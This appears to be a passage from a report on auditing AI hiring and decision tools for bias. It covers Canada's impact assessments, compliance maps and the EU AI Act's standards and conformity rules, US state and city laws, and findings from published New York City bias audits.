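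Scores from different versions aren't comparable either. The form for the old benefit claims has a raw score of 27 and is rated Level II, while another form for employment insurance, in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, has a raw score of 30 but is rated Level I. The most likely explanation is that the maximum score rose in the meantime. Out of 126 points, 30 is 24%, which falls in Level I.

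Departments also score themselves. Kaye reports that they do not have to work with the Secretariat's team, and that the official responsible for the technical side acknowledged that assessments vary in quality. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, anyone can fill in the online form as often as they like, and the government cannot see their answers. A department could therefore try several sets of answers before publishing one. If officials don't know an answer, the instructions tell them to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious on mitigation questions, since the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but on risk questions it makes a system look safer when officials know less about it.

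Departments must publish their final answers, and Level II also requires them to get an outside expert's review or publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) added questions on whether the training data contain biases, whether the system performs differently for different groups and whether any difference is justified. Officials still answer these questions themselves, but false answers to specific questions are easier to identify than vague assurances.

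*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the department's assessment of a visitor-visa sorting system with discussions among applicants on Reddit. The system was at Level II, again with "little to no impact" on rights and freedoms. Only nine of the 65 risk questions asked for a long explanation. Applicants wrote about delays that affected jobs, weddings and family visits, and one wanted her parents at her baby's birth. These posts are not a representative sample and cannot show whether the sorting system caused any particular delay. But the effect of a delay depends on the applicant's circumstances, which a multiple-choice answer for the whole system can't capture.

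Kaye's interviewees describe the purpose of Canada's score as deciding which safeguards a system needs, and the score is more defensible for that use than as a measurement of risk. Rough points can be good enough for sorting projects, as long as someone rechecks the ones close to a boundary. Departments also publish the points for each answer, so outsiders can find the odd weights and recalculate the result, which many commercial risk scores don't allow.

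### From legal article to finding

A compliance map gives each legal requirement its own row. The row starts with the legal article and names a control, which is a rule or routine meant to ensure compliance. It then lists a test of whether the control works, the evidence from that test and a finding. An auditor should be able to trace each row from the law to a dated evidence file and back.

The map also has to specify what evidence is sufficient. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) does this for bias audits by dividing each criterion into smaller ones. For example, the company must have completed a risk assessment, with evidence that it did so less than a year before the audit report. It must also disclose impact ratios, with evidence of how uncertain they are. Without such details, a company could satisfy a row of the map by uploading any document with the right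 title.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination and to take measures against them. A row for the CV tool might look like this, with invented results:

| Legal article | Control | Test | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 10: examine data for bias and act on it | The provider releases no version until a named manager has approved a bias check | Check who is represented in 10,000 past CVs, half of them from women, then score them with a cut-off of 70. The gap in selection rates between men and women must be below 5 points, including its margin of error | Dated report with the data and model versions: 30% of men and 28% of women pass; 95% confidence interval for the gap, 0.2 to 3.8 points | Met for sex at this cut-off. Not established for ethnicity, which the CVs do not record |

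The finding is rightly narrower than the legal article. If a company recorded it only as a green tick, the map would omit the cut-off and the fact that data on ethnicity were missing. The row also doesn't cover the data on which another company trained the rented language model, because the provider of the CV tool cannot inspect them. The map needs another row for what the provider demands from the model's supplier.

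### Where maps break

Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, meaning written policies, responsibilities and procedures for complying with the Act. Many companies already hold certificates for other management standards and would like to reuse them. ISO 9001 is the general standard for quality management. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation governs its development and use of AI. EN 18286:2026 is a European standard written for Article 17. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, an announcement from the European standards bodies CEN-CENELEC, calls it the first standard in support of the Act.

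Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) compared the three for BSI, the British standards body, in *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard*. BSI sells certification against the standards it publishes, so it benefits if companies conclude that their existing certificates are not enough. The table summarises the comparison and adds the matching parts of EN 18286.

| Article 17 requires | ISO 9001 | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
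|---|---|---|---|
| A strategy for complying with the Act | No match | No match | Clause 4.4 |
| Design controls and testing for each AI system | General product development | Requirements for processes; companies can select controls | Clauses 8.3 and 8.4 |
| Data management | No match | Controls that companies can select | Clause 8.5 |
| Monitoring after sale | No match | Evaluation of the organisation's performance | Clause 9.4 |
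| Reporting serious incidents | No match | No match | Clause 9.5 |
| Communication with authorities | No match | No match | Clause 7.3 |

Partial matches are more likely to mislead than empty cells, which anyone can see. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to evaluate its performance, and Article 17 requires it to monitor its systems after sale. A map could link the two because both involve checking performance. But an annual management review of the company's AI policy does not reveal that the CV tool has begun to reject more women. An auditor for ISO/IEC 42001 assesses how the organisation governs AI, whereas the Act requires the provider to show that each high-risk system complies.

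Standards use the word "quality" differently. In ISO 9001 it concerns the requirements of customers and other interested parties. The draft of EN 18286, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), equates it with meeting the Act's requirements for providers. A CV tool could satisfy the supermarket that uses it and still discriminate against some applicants.

Mapping software can spread these mistakes. Some products let a company answer a question once and apply the answer to linked requirements in other standards. *The Amplifier Effect* (2026) gives an upper limit for how far an error could spread this way. The actual effect depends on how many requirements the software links, and the researchers plan to measure it but have not yet done so. The danger seems real because one wrong "yes" could fill several rows of a compliance map, and a reader might take their agreement as confirmation.

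EN 18286 closes most of the gaps in the table by combining requirements for the organisation, including its management, staff and planning, with requirements for each AI system from design to use (clauses 8 and 9). *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, an analysis of the 2025 draft by the law firm CMS, describes how this should work in practice. The provider translates a legal requirement into a specific requirement for the system, sets an acceptance criterion, runs a reproducible test and keeps the written evidence. It must also check its suppliers, control changes and record why it chose a technical solution other than an official standard.

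Following EN 18286 does not establish that a particular system is fair. Naderi and colleagues state that the standard is neither a risk management system nor a procedure for assessing a product's conformity. The draft refers providers to two further standards for Article 10, prEN 18284 on data and prEN 18283 on bias. A certificate for EN 18286 could show that the provider of the CV tool has a procedure for testing bias, but a reader would still need the test results.

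BSI also wrongly claims in its presentation that every provider or deployer of a high-risk system will need a third-party conformity assessment. CMS describes a route that lets providers do the assessment themselves, and most high-risk systems in areas such as employment and credit do not need an outside audit before use. A company that built its compliance map from the presentation would add a requirement that is not in the law, and might pay BSI for an assessment it does not need.

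### The draft bias standard

The standards bodies opened the draft standard prEN 18283 for public comment in October 2026. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) describes its procedure. The provider identifies the groups at risk, starting with the categories in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. For each risk, it chooses a measure of bias and justifies the choice. It also sets its tolerances, meaning the errors or gaps it will accept, before testing. It records all this in a "bias profile" within the system's technical documentation.

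Fixing the tolerance in advance prevents the provider from seeing a gap of 8 points and then deciding that 10 is acceptable. The draft also requires the provider to prove that the system is acceptable. An ordinary significance test often finds no significant gap when there are few data. This happened in the earlier example with 50 applicants in group B, although the confidence interval for the gap reached 26 points. If the provider had set a tolerance of 10 points and had to show that the gap was smaller, the tool would fail on the same data. To pass, the provider would need data on more applicants and probably a fairer tool.

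Conversely, with a large sample, a gap can be statistically significant and still pass. The 2-point gap in the Article 10 row passes because its whole confidence interval lies below the tolerance of 5 points. Statistics can't establish whether 5 points is a fair tolerance.

Napolitano's main objection is that companies choose the fairness measure and applicants can't see which one they chose. The draft acknowledges that a system cannot satisfy every fairness measure at once, but lets the provider decide which to use. If a tool had equal error rates for two groups but an impact ratio of 0.64, its provider could choose error rates as the measure and pass. An auditor could confirm that the provider chose the measure beforehand and calculated it correctly, and could challenge a weak justification. But two competent providers could still reach opposite findings about the same tool.

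A single measure for every system might not be better, because a false alarm matters more in fraud detection than in a search for job candidates. Publishing the bias profile would address part of the objection without imposing one measure. Under the current draft, only the provider and the authorities see the profile. The draft requires tests of the data and the system's outputs, but only recommends tests of real-world outcomes. The provider of the CV tool would therefore have to check who receives a high score, but not who gets the job.

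### Turning the Act into benchmark scores

In October 2024, before any of these standards existed, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues released COMPL-AI, a project of ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI. They translated principles in the Act directly into technical requirements for language models and matched these with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. They then scored twelve models from 0 to 1 and found shortcomings in robustness, safety, diversity and fairness.

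This exercise was useful partly because it revealed how few good tests existed for some of the requirements. It was also an unofficial interpretation of the law, and the official standards have since taken a different approach. In October 2026 the EU cited EN 18286, a standard for procedures and records, in its Official Journal, so authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. The draft standard on bias leaves the choice of measure and tolerance to the provider, so neither it nor EN 18286 sets a common pass mark for a benchmark.

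A score of 0.8 on a bias benchmark therefore doesn't mark a legal threshold. If it is an average, it could combine three results of 0.95 and one of 0.35. The benchmark also tests the language model on its own, while the Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply to the CV tool, including its instructions and intended use. The same model could power a harmless recipe assistant. Benchmarks also can't measure compliance with some duties. A provider whose model achieved a perfect score could still breach Article 17 by having no procedure for reporting serious incidents.

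## What the law requires before and after deployment

Whether the law requires an outsider to check a company's bias figures and compliance map depends on where the company uses the system and, in the EU, on what the system is for. New York City requires an independent bias audit of the supermarket's CV tool every year but no monitoring between audits. The EU AI Act leaves the conformity assessment to the tool's provider but requires monitoring throughout the tool's life.

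### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

The Act uses two lists to determine which systems are high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including biometrics, education, employment, credit and policing. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices, and AI that performs a safety function in a product covered by these laws can also be high-risk.

The CV tool is on the Annex III list because it helps select job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, from an online guide to the Act, providers of Annex III systems other than biometric ones must follow the internal control procedure, which does not involve a notified body (an outside organisation that a member state has approved to carry out conformity assessments).

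Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*, the provider checks its own quality management system and examines the technical documentation to decide whether the AI system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, human oversight and accuracy. It also checks that the design process and the monitoring plan match the documentation. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. The mark means that the provider takes responsibility for the system's compliance, but an outsider may not have tested it.

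Providers of biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces or emotions, can choose between internal control and a notified body only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise they must use a notified body. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public supervisory authority takes the notified body's place.

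Once the EU has cited a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, providers that follow it gain a presumption of conformity, which authorities need evidence to overturn. EN 18286 creates this presumption only for the provider's quality management system, not for the absence of bias in its training data. It also does not allow providers to assess their own biometric systems, because that option depends on standards for the system itself.

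For AI in regulated products, the manufacturer follows the procedure in the relevant product law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, revised this part of the AI Act in July 2026. It clarifies that adding a high-risk AI component does not by itself require a manufacturer to hire an outside assessor. If the product law allows self-assessment based on harmonised standards, the manufacturer can still do so, provided it also applies standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for the system.

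These requirements do not apply in practice yet. The amendment postponed the rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, because standards were late and many member states had not set up the necessary authorities. It did not postpone the articles on conformity assessment and monitoring, but these concern only high-risk systems, and the rules that define such systems were postponed.

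### How the EU approves outside assessors

An organisation that wants to become a notified body applies to an authority in its member state. The organisation must be independent of the providers it assesses, have had no part in developing their systems, and employ competent staff. The 2026 amendment added a list of codes that specify the kinds of system a body may assess. Some codes refer to product laws, some to biometric uses, and others to the underlying technology, such as generative AI or systems that process text.

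The list has no code for hiring, credit or any other Annex III use apart from biometrics. So the provider of the CV tool apparently couldn't get a notified body's certificate under the Act, even if it wanted one. It could still hire an audit firm, but the firm's report would not replace the provider's own assessment. The Commission can later extend the notified-body procedure to other Annex III uses, but it must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies.

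Bodies that member states have already approved under the product laws can assess AI in those products if authorities have checked their independence and competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

The European Commission's *Annex VII* requires a notified body to examine the provider's quality management system and the documentation of the AI system. The body can obtain the training and test data where it needs them, and the trained model if other ways of verifying compliance have failed. After approval, it periodically audits the quality management system. Its certificate for an Annex III system is valid for at most four years unless renewed. The provider of a biometric system may therefore face repeated outside scrutiny, while the provider of a CV tool faces none unless an authority investigates.

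### When a change requires a new assessment

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The duty applies even if the current deployer keeps using the modified system. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

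Suppose the company that owns the language model updates it in June, and women's scores in the CV tool fall. If the tool no longer meets the Act's requirements as a result, the update is probably a substantial modification. But the provider can't know this without monitoring the tool, and a provider that measures very little may never notice that it needs a new assessment.

The amendment is meant to make it easier for providers to get information from their suppliers. The provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Authorities can fine companies that breach this duty. For the CV tool, such a contract could require advance notice of every model update and access to the old version for comparison. The Act doesn't specify either of these, so whether the contract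 includes them will depend largely on what a small software company can negotiate with a very large supplier.

A deployer can also become the provider by changing a tool's purpose. If the supermarket used a general document-summarising tool to rank applicants, it would have to assess the tool as a high-risk system. The original provider would have to supply documentation, disclose known failures and allow technical access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system.

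If a provider puts a system on the market before the postponed date, the high-risk rules apply to it only after a significant change in its design. This exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. For example, if one customer lawfully receives the CV tool in November 2027, the provider can sell the same model to others in 2028 without a conformity assessment, as long as the design stays the same. This gives the provider a reason to release early, and perhaps a reason not to redesign a tool that turns out to be biased. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

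### Monitoring and incident reports in the EU

The provider is responsible for post-market monitoring. Under the European Commission's *Article 72*, it must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime to evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act. The provider must base this work on a written plan, which forms part of the technical documentation.

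Article 72 does not specify how often providers must monitor, what they must measure or which results require action. A provider might satisfy it with a quarterly review of complaints and accuracy figures, which is much less than this field usually means by continuous monitoring. The article also does not specifically require providers to track selection rates by group. It does require them to check continued compliance, and the Act's risk management rules require them to evaluate new risks that the monitoring data reveal. If the data suggested that the CV tool had begun to reject more women, the provider would have to evaluate that risk.

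The Commission originally had to issue a binding template for the monitoring plan. The amendment replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, so that providers could adapt monitoring to their own organisations. Both are due by 2 September 2027, only three months before the rules apply to providers of Annex III systems.

The provider also depends on its customers for data. Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide, and the supermarket holds the real applicants' details. Under Article 26, deployers must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, and inform the provider if they discover a risk or a serious incident. A provider that wants monthly pass rates for men and women would be wise to ask for them in its instructions and its sales contract.

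Under Article 73, the provider must report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider generally has 15 days to report after it or the deployer becomes aware of the incident, but only 10 days for a death and 2 days for the most serious disruption of infrastructure or for widespread infringements. The provider must then investigate and take corrective action.

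Unlawful discrimination by a hiring tool could count as a serious incident because it breaches fundamental-rights law, but someone has to recognise it first. A drop in women's selection rate does not by itself establish a breach, and rejected applicants usually can't see the rates. Equality bodies may help, because the amended Article 77 lets authorities that protect fundamental rights obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority, which can request it from the provider or deployer.

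### Permission to use sensitive data

Testing for bias often requires data that companies have good reason not to collect. EU data-protection law specially restricts the use of data about ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation, among other things. These special restrictions don't cover sex or age, so a company can test for gaps between men and women more easily than for gaps between ethnic groups.

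The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use the restricted data to detect and correct bias. Since 27 July 2026, Article 4a has extended this permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. They may use such data only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough. They must also limit access, record their reasons, and delete the data once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Article 4a does not require providers or deployers to look for bias.

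A company that gathers sensitive data under Article 4a must not transmit it to other parties or let them access it, which could cause trouble for outside auditors. If the supermarket gathered applicants' ethnicity this way, it could calculate the selection rates itself and give an auditor the totals. It is less clear whether the auditor could inspect the individual records, even on the supermarket's premises. An auditor who can't do that has to trust the supermarket's calculation or find a way to check it without seeing the records. The same condition seems to prevent the supermarket from sending the records to the provider for monitoring.

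### New York City's yearly audit

Besides the yearly audit and published summary, Local Law 144 requires an employer to notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool, and to tell them which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process or an accommodation, but the city's rules do not require the employer to offer an alternative process.

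Local Law 144 sets no pass mark and lets an employer keep using a tool with a poor result. But other discrimination laws still apply, so publishing a low impact ratio could help applicants bring a case. Civil penalties under Local Law 144 run from $500 for a first violation to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

Changing the tool does not invalidate the audit, so the supermarket can rely on a March report until the following March even if the language model changes in June.

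### Federal law

US federal law has no general requirement to audit AI systems for bias, but Title VII gives employers a reason to do so, because they can be liable for a disparate impact even if they did not intend to discriminate.

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. It also told the Attorney General to examine whether federal law overrides state rules of this kind. The EEOC voted against the four-fifths rule in December 2026. An executive order cannot repeal Title VII, and applicants can still sue, but an employer now has less reason to expect that a low impact ratio alone will lead to a federal investigation.

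The order did not target disparate treatment, in which an employer treats someone differently because of a protected characteristic. A paired test that changes only the applicant's name produces evidence closer to that kind of claim. For federal enforcement, a gap in a paired test may therefore matter more than a larger gap in selection rates, even though the gap in selection rates may affect many more applicants.

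### Colorado's change of course

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect. According to *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, an analysis by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the old law would have imposed a duty of reasonable care and annual impact assessments. The new law requires neither of these, nor does it require a third-party audit.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, requires the supermarket to notify applicants that it uses the CV tool. If the tool materially influences a rejection, the supermarket has 30 days to explain the tool's role and the applicant's rights. The applicant can then request more information, including the tool's version number, and ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority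 to change the decision and must not simply default to the tool's output.

The Colorado law has unusually detailed rules on versions. Providers must notify deployers of material updates within a reasonable time, including changes to model parameters or default settings that are likely to affect the results. They must also keep version identifiers and change logs for three years. With these records, someone could later find out whether the version that rejected an applicant was the one an auditor had tested. The rules are again weakest for rented models, because the law excludes a company whose component ends up in a decision-making tool without its actual knowledge. The owner of a general language model may therefore not have to notify anyone.

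Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, companies generally have 60 days to fix a violation if the Attorney General considers it fixable, unless they acted knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature provided $46,190 for the first financial year, assuming the work would need less than half of one full-time employee, so there may be few investigations.

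The law's details are not final. The Attorney General's department published interim draft rules on 6 October 2026 and said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, objects that this statement is not binding and asks for at least twelve months after the final rules. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) said that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay the law.

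### California's rules for employers

California has regulated automated hiring tools under its ordinary employment discrimination law since October 2025. The state's Civil Rights Council does not require bias audits, but under its regulations, evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant when an applicant sues. A court can consider the quality, recency, scope and results of the testing, and how the employer responded. Employers must keep records from their automated systems for four years.

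This gives employers a reason to repeat their tests. A supermarket that relied on a two-year-old audit of an earlier model would have weaker evidence than one that had tested the current version last month. Ignoring a poor result could also count against the supermarket.

California's separate privacy rules on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them with Colorado's law. The California rules cover only businesses above certain size or data thresholds, and only systems that make significant decisions without real human involvement. The CV tool could qualify because nobody reads the CVs it rejects. If it does, the business must generally offer an opt-out or an appeal to a human. There is an exception for tools that only assess an applicant's ability to do the job, if they work for that purpose and do not discriminate unlawfully. An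 employer relying on this exception should have test results to support it.

### California's approval scheme for AI auditors

Two California laws from 2026 deal with the auditors themselves. The first, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up, by 1 January 2028, a system for designating "independent verification organizations" (IVOs). An applicant must submit its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant has enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the companies it assesses.

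An IVO can accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment must not depend on the result. This rules out only the most obvious conflict of interest. The agency must develop procedures for suspending or removing IVOs, for example if they misrepresent facts in an audit report. Each IVO must report annually on its methods and on changes in its funding or governance that could affect its independence.

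Under SB 813, no company has to hire an independent verification organization (IVO). If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under the scheme's standards is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. Lawmakers removed a state AI commission from SB 813 in amendments on 24 August, according to a letter from BSA, a software-industry association, though some descriptions still mention it. BSA welcomed the amendments but still considered a state-specific scheme premature.

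The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, which people will be able to use to report misconduct. According to CalMatters' record of the bill, no one may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from that date without being registered. Registration would therefore be mandatory for this work, whereas designation as an IVO is a voluntary additional status. CIO Dive reports that the register also comes with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

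Neither law is limited to frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI), and neither specifically requires a bias test. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems necessary for an AI system to comply with state law. An audit of how an employer prevents discrimination by its CV tool could plausibly meet this definition, since discrimination breaches state law. An audit that only calculates impact ratios might not, because it examines results rather than controls. Until the agency or a court clarifies this, a firm that performs New York-style bias audits can't be sure whether it will need to register in California.

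Much of the political interest is in frontier safety. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that helped shape some of the bills, presents the California laws as a basis for auditing powerful models. It also describes an Illinois law whose rules on catastrophic risk require frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year. Virginia has only ordered a study of how the state could license auditors.

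Approval schemes can exclude auditors who lack expertise or independence, but even approved auditors will lack some of the methods they need, because those methods don't exist yet. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that it remains very difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. SB 813 partly allows for this by requiring the agency to review its criteria regularly and revise them as technology and good practice change.

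### The regimes compared

The EU rows describe the duties from the postponed dates onwards.

| Regime | Who assesses | When | How often | What must be watched afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: hiring, credit and other Annex III uses except biometrics | The provider | Before sale or use | Again after a substantial modification | The provider monitors performance and compliance for the system's lifetime and reports serious incidents |
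| EU AI Act: biometrics | The provider if it fully applies the standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body or public authority | Before sale or use | After a substantial modification; a notified body's certificate lasts up to four years | As above, plus surveillance of the quality management system if a notified body is involved |
| EU AI Act: AI in regulated products | The manufacturer or a notified body, depending on the product law | Before sale or use | As the product law requires, and after a substantial modification | As for other high-risk systems; providers can combine this with existing product monitoring |
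| New York City, Local Law 144 | An independent auditor | Within the year before use | Yearly | Nothing between audits |
| US federal employment law | No required assessor | No fixed date | No fixed interval | No AI-specific monitoring; employers remain liable for discrimination |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | No required assessor | Notice to applicants before use | No repeat assessment | Providers notify deployers of material updates; both keep records for three years |
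| California employment rules | No required assessor; testing counts as evidence | No fixed date | No fixed interval, but recent tests carry more weight | Employers keep records for four years |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | An IVO or registered auditor, if a company chooses an audit | IVO criteria due by 2028; register by 2029 | No required audits; IVOs report yearly to the state | No monitoring of AI systems; the state oversees the auditors |
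| Illinois frontier law | An independent auditor | For frontier developers only | Yearly | Developers update their risk framework every year |

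## What published audits, auditors and enforcement records show

New York City's bias-audit law has been in force since July 2023. Gerchick and colleagues, from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and three universities, collected every published audit they could find up to early November 2024. The city keeps no central list, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations. Some reports cover several tools or jobs, so the 44 reports contain 116 audits.

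The collection is probably incomplete, and it isn't a random sample. Some employers overwrote old audits by posting new ones at the same web address. One report disappeared from its website before the team had checked its figures. Employers with poor results may also be missing, since those that drop a tool after a bad audit have no reason to publish the audit.

### What the published audits contain

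Of the 116 audits, 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. New York's categories produce 23 ratios per audit. The ratios for the most selected sex, ethnic group and combination of the two equal 1 by definition, which leaves 20 that could be low. Gerchick and colleagues report that an earlier, smaller search by Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) found 96% of 386 published ratios above 0.8. If each of the 20 ratios had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, 56% of audits would contain at least one low ratio. The two findings are therefore compatible, and the 53% figure doesn't mean that half the tools discriminated.

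None of the low ratios came from comparisons by sex alone. When the team treated the comparisons by sex, by race and by both as separate sets of results, 23% of the sets included a ratio below 0.8. In 41% of those sets, a group of non-white applicants had a rate less than four-fifths of a white group's. The other sets showed no clear pattern.

Some of the published ratios don't follow the city's formula, which divides each group's rate by the rate of the most selected group. That formula can't produce a ratio above 1, but 54% of the audits reported at least one. Most of these audits came from one firm, DCI Consulting Group, whose method of combining results sometimes led it to use a different reference group. A lower reference rate raises every ratio. If a tool selects 60% of one group, 50% of a second and 42% of a third, the third group's ratio is 0.70 with the first group as the reference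 and 0.84 with the second.

The data behind the ratios are also hard to judge. Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, 16% used test data, and the researchers couldn't identify the source for the other 9%. At least one auditor generated the test scores with a random-number function. Those scores didn't depend on the tool, so the audit would have produced much the same result whether the tool was fair or biased. In another audit, the test data gave every group the same selection rate. Historical data come from real use, but employers may pool their records, and readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit.

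Gerchick and colleagues also found "silent duplicates", identical results that appear more than once without explanation. Audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seem to include results from the same analyses of HireVue's tools. All the duplicates were in DCI's audits. Pooling is legal and may explain some of them, but the researchers couldn't establish the cause in every case. JetBlue's audit may therefore include figures that also describe applicants to other companies. The duplicates also mean the 116 audits contain fewer than 116 independent pieces of evidence.

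Employers must publish the date on which they began using the tool, but the researchers couldn't find it in 86% of the audits. In 62%, they couldn't tell which jobs the audit covered. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 had a follow-up in 2024, and some of the follow-ups appeared to use data from the same period as the original. Without version numbers, the researchers couldn't tell whether a different ratio came from a change in the tool, the applicants or the auditor's selection of data.

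Some companies still made broad claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the audit's public version gave no group sizes. A dashboard based entirely on test data showed every result in green. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards even when most applicants' demographic details were missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

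### When applicants' sex or ethnicity is unknown

In 83% of the audits, the sex or ethnicity of some applicants was missing. Several audits had more applicants with missing details than with known ones. The city's rules require auditors to count these people but leave them out of the ratios. To find out how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated what would happen if all of them belonged to the same group:

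lowest possible selection rate = known members selected ÷ (known members + unknown applicants)

highest possible selection rate = (known members selected + unknown applicants) ÷ (known members + unknown applicants)

The first formula assumes that the tool rejected every unknown applicant, and the second that it selected them all. Dividing each rate by the known rate of the most selected group gives the bounds on the impact ratio.

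Suppose the supermarket's CV tool selects 300 of 600 men and 180 of 400 women, and another 100 applicants didn't state their sex. The published rates are 50% and 45%, so the ratio of women's rate to men's is 0.90. If all 100 were women, the women's rate could be anywhere from 36% (180 ÷ 500) to 56% (280 ÷ 500), depending on how many were selected. The ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.72 to 1.12, which means it could fall below the four-fifths threshold even though the published ratio is above it.

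The lower bound was below 0.8 for 70% of the published ratios that the researchers could test in this way. They acknowledge that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. In the supermarket example, 40 of the 100 would then be women, and the range would narrow to between 0.82 and 1.00. But this assumption is also hard to trust, because people who expect discrimination may be less willing to state their ethnicity. Both percentages are the share of ratios that could be below 0.8, not the share that probably are.

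The researchers recommend that auditors also report how many of the applicants who didn't state their sex were selected, which is possible because the tool scored them too. If the supermarket's tool selected 45 of these 100 applicants, the ratio would be 0.74 in the worst case for women, where all 45 were men and the 55 rejected were women, and 1.10 if the sexes were reversed. This figure doesn't narrow the range by much, so persuading more applicants to state their sex would help more.

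Missing data matter most for the smallest groups. If a tool selected two of five Native Hawaiian applicants and 20 other applicants gave no ethnicity, the group's true selection rate could be anything from 8% to 88%.

### Why few employers publish an audit

Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, while an industry report had found that more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants. Tracking software doesn't always score or rank people, and Local Law 144 covers a tool only if its output largely determines the decision, so the gap doesn't show that nearly all of these companies are breaking the law.

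Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies to it. Wright and colleagues, who had found 13 separate audit reports, called this situation "null compliance" because nobody can tell whether a missing audit is a violation without knowing which employers the law covers. Groves and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *Auditing Work*. An employer with no published audit may have no tool to audit, may use one that falls outside the law, may have commissioned an audit without publishing it, or may be ignoring the law.

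A rival of the supermarket could buy the same CV tool, describe its score as one factor among several and decide that it doesn't need an audit. Applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision.

This discretion was controversial before the law took effect. Groves and colleagues examined the 46 public comments on the final draft of the rules. Civil-society groups often asked the city to remove the condition that a tool must "substantially assist" a decision, because employers could use the condition to exempt themselves. Industry commenters wanted to keep it, and the city kept it.

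Groves and colleagues found 19 audits in the law's first months, including five from vendors that had no duty to commission one. They call this "extremely low compliance", a stronger claim than their own reasoning supports. The number is surprisingly low for a city with many thousands of employers, but it can't show how much of the shortfall comes from law-breaking and how much from a narrow definition.

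### Auditors on access and selective data

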